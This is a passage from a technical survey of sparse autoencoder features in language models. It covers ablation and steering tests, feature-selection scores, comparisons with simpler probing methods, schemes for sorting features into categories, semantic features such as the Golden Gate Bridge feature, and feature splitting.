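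Cho and colleagues also checked whether the model still ranked the word about as highly at the same layer after the ablation. It did for 96–98% of features in Llama Scope, compared with 71% in Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. Llama Scope seems to have more redundant features, which compensate for the ablated one. However, the difference could partly come from the models, since Llama Scope was tested on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope on Gemma models, and Gemma Scope's figure was 91% on Gemma 3 1B.

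A comparison within one model is more convincing. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope, but in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. The activation function doesn't explain the difference, because a controlled test that changed only that function favoured JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses. Cho and colleagues suspect that other details of training explain it. A finding that a feature is necessary may not hold for another autoencoder trained on the same model.

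### Input scores and output scores

The "primary" and "hair" features described earlier, of which only "hair" steered the model coherently, come from a broader study by Arad and colleagues of which features are worth steering with. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether the feature really makes the model produce the tokens. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest:

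$$S_{out} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score almost equals the token's probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81.

In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Steering with the few features that scored high on both often made the model produce a word that commonly appears with the labelled word. For instance, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

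Discarding features with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Some of this improvement is circular, because the output score and the measure of success both use the same 20 tokens. Even so, a label written from activating text seems to be a poor guide to steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) raises the same concern about labels written from top-activating examples.

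### Discovery scores and interventions

Researchers often start with a behavior instead of a feature. They use contrastive selection to rank features by how strongly their activations are associated with the behavior, then ablate or steer the highest-ranked ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such rankings predict the effects of intervening.

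One example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first for this kind of task barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the model's activity only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, which suggests that this feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

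A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, and a regression on it gives a slope of 1, but steering it alone changes nothing. More ordinary text wouldn't show that the first number has no effect, because a model that used it instead of the second would behave identically on all of that text. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the model's activity in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary prompts, no statistic from those prompts can by itself determine the effect.

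The researchers have access to the model itself, however, so they can compute how sensitive the output is to each number. The predicted effect of a small intervention is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the change the intervention makes and $\nabla F$ is the gradient, meaning the output's sensitivity to each number. In the toy case, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla F = (0, 1)$, so the prediction is 0, which is correct. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

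Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% largely because they read only the last token, so they predicted no effect for features active only earlier in the prompt, which the researchers counted as an error. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was also typically more than a hundred times the actual effect of a small change to the feature.

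Researchers would also pick different features depending on the selection method. Ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient, for every model and task. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that taking the top-scoring features is not the best way to choose features for steering.

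Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they can be inaccurate for large ones. They remained fairly accurate for changes about as large as a feature's highest natural activation, but for most features they failed at five times that size. They therefore can't replace running the intervention at the strength a researcher plans to use.

### Features compared with simpler methods

A feature that passes these tests may still be worse than a simpler method at detecting or steering a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It used 500 feature labels at each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B as concepts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts with and without each concept. The paper then compared several ways of detecting the concept in text and of making the model include it in answers (steering). For steering, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to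 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light finetuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
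| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat autoencoder features at both tasks.

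Choosing the feature with labelled texts closed most of the gap in detection, so the poor detection score probably reflects bad labels more than a lack of suitable features. It didn't improve steering at all. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. Detection was a fairly easy test, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied detection more thoroughly, with 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw residual stream.

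With enough autoencoders to choose from, one will beat ordinary methods on some task by luck. So the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plentiful data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. They also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse when test texts differed from the training texts.

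Feature labels did help explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one labelled "materials for scientific experiments". Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024.

### The replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Wu and colleagues had reported average scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. With the filter, these rose to 0.546 and 0.470. The layer 31 result beat every other method that adds a direction, but was far below the 1.072 for prompting.

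Some of this gain is unrelated to the output score. The rerun gave 0.293 and 0.387 without any filtering, so most of the improvement at layer 31 came from repeating the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge might explain the difference between runs. The filter also removes concepts along with their features, while the scores for the rival methods are averages over all 500 concepts.

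In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to features that are often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others, dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, which is far above the reported result for difference in means but below prompting.

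Their checks help to show which choices mattered:

- Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, as did using less sparse autoencoders.
- The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so the improvement isn't only a matter of wording.
- Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is an easier instruction than many automatically written labels. On the rating for the presence of the concept, though, features nearly caught up with prompting.

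Jørgensen and Hansen also say they depart from AxBench by choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. That choice probably explains little, because AxBench also chose a separate strength for each concept, although it used 10 instructions per concept and the newer study used 20.

The studies differ most in how they chose concepts. Wu and colleagues started with a random sample of automatic labels, which they acknowledge are often shallow or wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics that their autoencoder happened to represent well, and compared the results with LoRA scores for other concepts. Their study shows that some features have accurate labels and steer well, but not that a researcher who needs to control a particular behavior will find such a feature, or that the feature would beat difference in means on the same concept. It also doesn't affect the detection results of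 Kantamneni and colleagues. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, because difference in means and probes need labelled examples of a chosen concept.

### Side effects and damaged text

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. The first, stability, is how consistently steering a feature changes the logits across contexts. The second, collateral spread, is how many other features in a later layer the steering disturbs, relative to its effect on the logits.

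Before any steering, Duan could partly predict how stable a feature would be on new text and how much steering it would disturb other features, using statistics such as how close the feature's direction lies to those of other features. In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean were more stable and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, their only advantage was that they disturbed fewer features, and in the small model Pythia-70M, only the gain in stability was statistically clear. The most useful predictors differed between models, so a screening rule from one model may not work on another.

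Steering a feature more strongly does more damage to the model's output. Wu and colleagues found that with every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the strength increased, and in earlier layers the concept eventually became less evident. But some features have little effect unless they are steered strongly. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model failed to reach the steering threshold even at the highest strength, as did 46% at layer 36. Steering at more tokens also does damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 2 2B at a larger share of tokens increased both repetition and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is.

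Steering can easily appear to succeed when it has only damaged the text. If the goal is to make a model less toxic, for example, gibberish scores very well because it contains no insults. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found this problem with a common method that steers along the difference between two sets of examples. The method's largest reductions in toxicity came only where fluency dropped sharply. The researchers could see this because their judge rated fluency as well as toxicity.

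Counting words has the same weakness when the goal is to add a concept, because twenty repetitions of "hair" would get the highest possible count. Arad and colleagues therefore discarded any strength that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average, and also took perplexity into account. AxBench reduces the problem by taking the harmonic mean of its three ratings. An answer rated 2 for the concept and 0 for both fluency and instruction-following would have an ordinary average of 0.67, but its harmonic mean is 0.

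Judges can also miss a concept that is present. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were clearly about the intended topic, or something very close to it, but had received a concept rating of 0.

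## Sorting features into categories and counting them

A label describes only one of the thousands of features in a layer, so researchers summarize the layer by sorting its features into a few categories and reporting the share in each, for instance that 41% are semantic. These shares depend on the model, but also on how the researchers define the categories and treat features that fit two of them or none.

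### A five-way sort of GPT-2 XL

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, wanted to know which kinds of feature best predict brain scans of people listening to stories. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. For each feature, they gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activated it most, with five tokens of context each. GPT-4 had to write a short description and choose exactly one of five classes:

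- **Semantic** features activate on tokens that share a meaning, such as "sad", "joy" and "dread".
- **Syntactic** features follow grammatical role. One activates on "who", "that" and "which" at the start of relative clauses.
- **Lexical** features follow surface form, such as the endings "-ment" and "-ness".
- **Prediction** features have activations that correlate at more than 0.5 with the entropy of the model's provisional next-token prediction at that layer. A tuned lens, a small trained map from a layer's vector to token probabilities, supplies this prediction.
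- **Other** features show no consistent pattern.

| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 24 | Layer 44 | Approximate number at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 8% | 41% | 22% | 6,700 |
| Syntactic | 22% | 22% | 13% | 3,600 |
| Lexical | 55% | 11% | 5% | 1,800 |
| Prediction | 5% | 18% | 37% | 2,900 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 23% | 1,300 |

Lexical features dominate at layer 0, where the residual stream still consists mostly of the token's own vector. The share of semantic features peaks halfway through the model, and prediction features are the largest class from layer 36 onwards. This resembles the shift from recognising tokens to predicting them that Liu and Deng found in Llama's weights. The share of syntactic features changes least, staying between 21% and 27% until layer 28.

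### Agreement between labellers

Two graduate students in computational linguistics checked samples of 500 features, 100 from each class. Guo, Wu and Yiu report a kappa of 0.81, with disagreement on 14% of all features, and say the students relabeled 11% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic. But in their breakdown for layer 24, the students moved 18% of the semantic features and about 21% of all features in the sample to another class. Chance agreement is 20% with five equal classes, so the 21% implies a kappa of about 0.73.

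If the breakdown holds for all of layer 24, correcting these errors lowers the semantic share from 41% to 36%, or about 800 fewer features, and raises "other" from 8% to 14%. The main reason is that the students saw no consistent pattern in 9% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic.

The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus relabel 200 features. On semantic features, its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.87, compared with 0.78 between GPT-4 and the students. The researchers acknowledge that language models may share habits that people don't. Both models also used the same prompt template, so this check provides little evidence about how much the choice of examples matters.

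The choice of activating examples can matter more than the choice of explainer model, at least for label scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features. For detection scores in two models, the proportion was 0.75 and 0.85 with different explainers, but only 0.18 and 0.07 with new activating examples. Categories may be more stable than scores, since the wording of the labels stayed similar even when the scores changed.

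Moderate labelling errors matter little for the brain study, because semantic features remained the best predictors of the scans even after the researchers changed a fifth of the labels at random. Errors matter more for someone studying a single "semantic" feature, because the students would have rejected that label for nearly one in five such features.

### Where formatting and meta-cognitive features would go

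The scheme has no class for formatting features or for features about the model itself, so GPT-4 had to put any such features in another class. A feature that activates on bullet characters would probably count as lexical. One that stays active throughout a list, whatever the words, might count as syntactic if GPT-4 treated a place in a list as a grammatical role, and otherwise as "other". That the table gives no share for formatting is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 XL lacks formatting features.

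Uncertainty features would fall into two classes. A feature for hedging words would be semantic, while a feature whose activation rises with the model's entropy would belong to prediction. Prediction is the only class of the five whose definition refers to a measurement of the model. A refusal feature has no equivalent measurement, so GPT-4 would have to classify it by the text that activates it, most likely as semantic.

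The prediction class is less clear in practice than its definition suggests. GPT-4's prompt contains only tokens and their context, so the correlation with entropy has to be calculated separately. The class's share of layer 24 also depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 18% to 24% when the cut-off is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 and falling to 11% when it is raised to 0.7. The paper's clear example of a prediction feature activates on stock phrases such as "For example, consider" and "In conclusion, we find", which the annotators described as highly predictable. One would expect such a feature to correlate negatively with entropy, not positively.

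Another feature activates on "suddenly", "surprisingly" and "unexpectedly", and the annotators called it borderline between the prediction and semantic categories. These examples can't show whether the feature tracks words for surprise or the model's difficulty in predicting the text.

A scheme with more suitable class names can have the same problem. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied whether models see connections between unrelated events, and designed classes for their tasks, such as "negative behaviors", "rating scale" and "analytical framework". GPT-4o suggested a class for each feature, and two experts then each chose a class independently. The experts agreed on 84.2% of features (kappa 0.79), although seeing the same suggestions probably increased their agreement. Features that fitted several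 classes were assigned to the dominant one, and those with no well-supported interpretation were labelled "Uncategorized".

Mai and colleagues define "analytical framework" features as those that track instructions to analyse causes, although the name sounds like a description of how the model is thinking. Activity in this class rose when the researchers added a prompt telling the model to weigh evidence and consider alternative explanations. At least part of the rise may reflect the extra words in the prompt.

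### Features that are active on much of the text

Sorting by the top 20 tokens works poorly for a feature that is active on a third of all text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies these dense features, mainly in Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. It defines a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

Researchers first checked whether dense features are an accident of training. They removed the directions covered by one autoencoder's dense features from the model's activity, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of other features, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder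 needs two features to represent both directions along a line.

Sun and colleagues then gave each class its own test:

| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Correlates at more than 0.4, positively or negatively, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text |
| Context binding | When steering changes the topic of the continuation, it changes to the expected one more than 75% of the time |
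| Entropy regulation | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies within the ten directions that affect next-token scores least |
| Letter signals | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, start with the same character |
| Part of speech | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the feature is active, with an AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Points nearly the same way as the direction in which the model's activity varies most (cosine similarity above 0.75) |

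Position features are the closest to formatting. A paragraph-position feature still tracked the real paragraphs after the researchers added extra line breaks to a text. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) describes similar position features, mostly in early layers, in a model that processes chemical formulas instead of prose.

Context-binding features seem to have no fixed subject. One pair of features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs moved the model's continuation towards whichever topic the feature had marked in that text. When a judge model compared the continuations with activating examples, its answer was uncertain in 2–5% of cases if the examples came from the same text and 53–80% if they came from other texts. A label written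 from many different texts would therefore be too vague to predict what steering does. However, the researchers can't rule out that these features have some fixed but very abstract meaning.

The entropy class depends on how the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size just before computing the next-token scores. Because that size is fixed, a large component in a direction that barely affects the scores shrinks everything else, which brings the scores closer together. For example, if the gap between two candidate tokens falls from 4 logits to 2, the probability of the leading one falls from 98% to 88%. The activation of one pair of features in layer 25 correlated strongly with the model's output entropy, and ablating the pair lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as this explanation predicts. Some other features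 that passed the test had a negligible effect on entropy.

The entropy features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and they mostly promote junk tokens. Sorting features by that text would probably put them in "other", even though one pair is closely tied to how uncertain the model is.

Dense features also change with depth, in much the same order as the classes in GPT-2 XL. Features for parts of speech and for position within a sentence or paragraph appear early, context-binding features appear in the middle, and letter signals become dense only at the last layer. Some features passed more than one test, so the researchers used a fixed order of priority to count each one only once. For example, a feature that tracked both sentence position and part of speech would count as a position feature. The six classes accounted for less than half of the dense features.

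### One word, several kinds of feature

Classes also overlap because a model has to represent a word's spelling, grammar and meaning in the same vector. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four features respond noticeably to "growing":

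| Label written by a person | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45% | Lexical or semantic |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% | Prediction or syntactic |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12% | Lexical or syntactic |
| Verbs related to the human body | 8% | Semantic |

The class of the "grow" feature depends on which examples you read. Its strongest activations are on forms of "grow", which suggests a lexical feature, but weaker ones include "rise" and "expand", which suggests a semantic one. For the feature that predicts "me", the human-written label describes the output, while the automatic label mostly describes the input: first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time. Someone sorting features could reasonably put this one in different classes depending on which label they used. Grindrod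 picked this word because so few features respond to it, and most words are messier. He concludes that features don't look like the basic parts of word meanings.

Researchers can use words with two senses to estimate roughly how many features respond to a word's form instead of its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports the share of a word's active features that respond similarly to both of its senses. In an autoencoder with 32,000 features per layer, this share ranged from 18% to 32% across layers. Some of these features may respond to spelling, and others to something else the two senses have in common, such as being nouns.

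### What else changes the counts

The wording of a label can change which category a feature is put in. Grindrod randomly sampled automatically generated feature labels for Gemma 2 2B, and the five from layer 0 included "references to salt in various contexts" and "references to air conditioning systems". Someone who sorted only the labels would probably call these features semantic, but features so early in the model may mainly respond to particular words, so someone who looked at the activating tokens might call them lexical.

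Short labels also hide differences between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a collection of 722 hand-labelled features that share 235 labels. The label "plural nouns" applies to 101 features, or 14% of the collection, but is only 0.4% of the distinct labels. Neither percentage is a good estimate for a whole autoencoder, because the collection covers some subjects much more heavily than others.

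Even for a narrow category, the number of features depends heavily on the cut-off. Cho and colleagues counted features that respond to one word and its variants in the small version of GPT-2. 7,171 features met their loosest rule and 148 met their strictest, which required the top token to stand out more, a larger share of the 20 strongest examples to be the same word, and that word to be complete instead of a fragment. They settled on a rule that 364 features met, 91% of them in layer 0.

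Their method found almost no such features in Llama Scope, because converting its autoencoders from TopK to JumpReLU had changed the activation values. They found 2,872 when they searched the decoder directions instead.

How the number of features in an autoencoder affects the mix of categories is less clear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a case of absorption, in which a general feature for female words stopped activating on "Lily" and "Sue" in a larger autoencoder that had a separate feature for each name. Of these features, the smaller autoencoder would be counted as having one semantic feature, and the larger as having one semantic and two lexical features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) similarly reports that features in larger autoencoders tend to represent specific tokens.

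Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute that features generally split as autoencoders grow. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a vector. Many features of the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, and large enough autoencoders contained both general features and their special cases. If language models behave the same way, a larger autoencoder would mostly add specific features, so the share of general ones could fall without any of them disappearing. The study of words with two senses also found that size had little effect. With 128,000 features instead of 32,000, the share responding to both senses was 22–33%.

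The training objective also affects the counts. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes autoencoders whose training uses the order of the text. One group of their features mostly captures meaning and context, while the features of two ordinary designs mostly capture syntax. The paper also lists 15 features whose descriptions mention "the", all from a single layer of one public autoencoder of an ordinary design. Each counts as a separate lexical or syntactic feature, although together they may cover little more than that one word.

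## Semantic features

A semantic feature responds to a particular meaning across different wordings. It should stay active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as in a translation, and switch off when the same words appear with a different meaning. A label such as "Arabic" or "confusion" doesn't show whether a feature would pass either test.

### Arabic script and DNA

In a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that activates on Arabic text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The feature responds to the script rather than the meaning. It also activates on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script but are not closely related to Arabic, and it would almost certainly stay off for an English translation of an Arabic text, because 98% of its strong activations are on Arabic script. It doesn't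 activate on all Arabic script, however. In several examples it was off on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second feature was active in exactly those places.

The DNA feature activates on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and promotes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". It is somewhat more abstract than a match for those four letters. The researchers compared it with an automatic test for DNA that accepted only those letters, and nearly all the disagreements they examined were real DNA that the test had missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. The feature was also active on the end of "5'-", a conventional way to introduce a sequence, before the first DNA letter. It therefore follows the notation for DNA sequences, and nothing in these examples suggests that it also responds to ordinary prose about genes, as a semantic DNA feature would.

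### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues looked for more abstract features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Their three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation.

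The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Many features respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first among those that remained, which is hard to explain if it only detects particular words.

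Even so, several features share the work on a single word. These are the five most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge":

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu

The researchers steered the model by holding a feature at a fixed activation at every token. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

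Getting interesting results usually required setting a feature's activation outside its natural range. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around a hundred times the feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

### Code errors and addition

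The code-error feature, from the smallest autoencoder, passes both checks. It is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence giving directions. It also activates on division by zero, array overflows and calls that pass text to a function that takes a number, so it detects more than typos. These errors have little wording in common. The researchers don't claim that it covers every error, and they suspect that other features represent other kinds.

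Steering the feature had matching effects. At three times the feature's maximum activation, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to faulty code with the output the code would have given without the bug. When the researchers also added the start of a new line of code to the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this result depended on the details of the prompt.

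Another feature activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on a function called "bar" if "bar" adds or calls another function that adds, but not if "bar" multiplies. The name is the same each time, so the feature must depend on what the code does. Increasing the feature's activation on a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 and say that the function returns a sum.

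Templeton and colleagues also compared feature steering with difference in means on seven features that had already steered well, usually with only one or two examples containing the concept and one or two without it. Difference in means worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. It did better in AxBench, but AxBench used many more labelled texts and didn't start from features known to work. An autoencoder feature may have the advantage when examples are scarce.

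### Concepts the prompt doesn't mention

Semantic features can also represent things the text doesn't mention. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, capitals and three things the prompt doesn't mention: California, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

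On a second prompt, about the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features mattered most, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This would be expected if the model uses these features for particular steps and not for anything related to Bryant. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mainly concerned the words of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

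In the Sacramento prompt, a feature's activation was a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers and California features were both important, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation across the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, so someone who read only the labels of the most active features would have missed most of the reasoning.

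### Specificity at strong and weak activations

A feature is specific if the labelled concept is present whenever the feature is active. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a four-point scale:

| Rating | How the label fits the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part far from the marked text |
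| 2 | Loosely related to the marked text, or related to text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

The four features were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers chose them because they were easy to interpret, so the results are weak evidence about a typical feature. The ratings were consistently high at strong activations and fell as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and the transit feature activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which "through-holes" to use.

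The Arabic-script feature allows a more exact measurement because software can recognise the script. Arabic script accounts for 98% of tokens at strong activations but 25% at the weakest, which is still nearly 200 times the script's share of all the text. Weak activations therefore still carry some information.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak activations that don't seem to fit a feature's label. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated two concepts badly, or interference from other features may activate the feature by accident. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations. If weak activations are accidental, researchers can safely ignore them, and Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations to zero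 can improve specificity with little loss in reconstruction quality. But if the label is slightly wrong, ignoring weak activations would hide evidence of the error.

The researchers found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same model, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found this with base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An autoencoder with 512 features had one base64 feature. One with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. One with 16,384 features had many more.

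The digit feature reflects how the model's text is divided into tokens. Neighbouring digits usually become a single token, so the token after a single-digit token is unlikely to be a digit, and the feature predicts this. The researchers hadn't expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64.

Training favours splitting because it reduces error without activating more features per token. Suppose the model represents a base64 letter as (1, 0.2) and a base64 digit as (1, −0.2). An autoencoder with room for one feature can do no better than the direction (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.04 each time. With room for two features, it can give each vector its own direction and remove the error, and only one of the two is active at any token. But both vectors still contain (1, 0), and later layers could use that shared part to recognise base64 in general.

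Splitting therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the broad concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a mathematical analysis of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and argues that these methods can't avoid splitting hierarchies of concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that a split may reflect the model's structure or may only improve the training objective. It describes a case in GPT-2 where narrower features were no clearer. A yes-or-no fact about position in a sentence was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

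Other splits reflect differences in what the model predicts. For example, a broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco feature split as follows:

| Autoencoder size | Features never active in the test sample | Approximate number in use | San Francisco features |
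|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The model therefore has no single San Francisco feature, and a particular autoencoder may find one or several. Suppressing the topic with the largest autoencoder might require ablating all eleven, and monitoring only one would miss text that activates only the other ten. Absorption can make this worse, because any broad feature that remains may fail to activate on some relevant text.

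Larger autoencoders also find concepts that smaller ones miss. The two larger autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated new features from split ones by inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the combined version counted it twice. They found both kinds of feature in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that only about a third of features are new when an autoencoder doubles in size.

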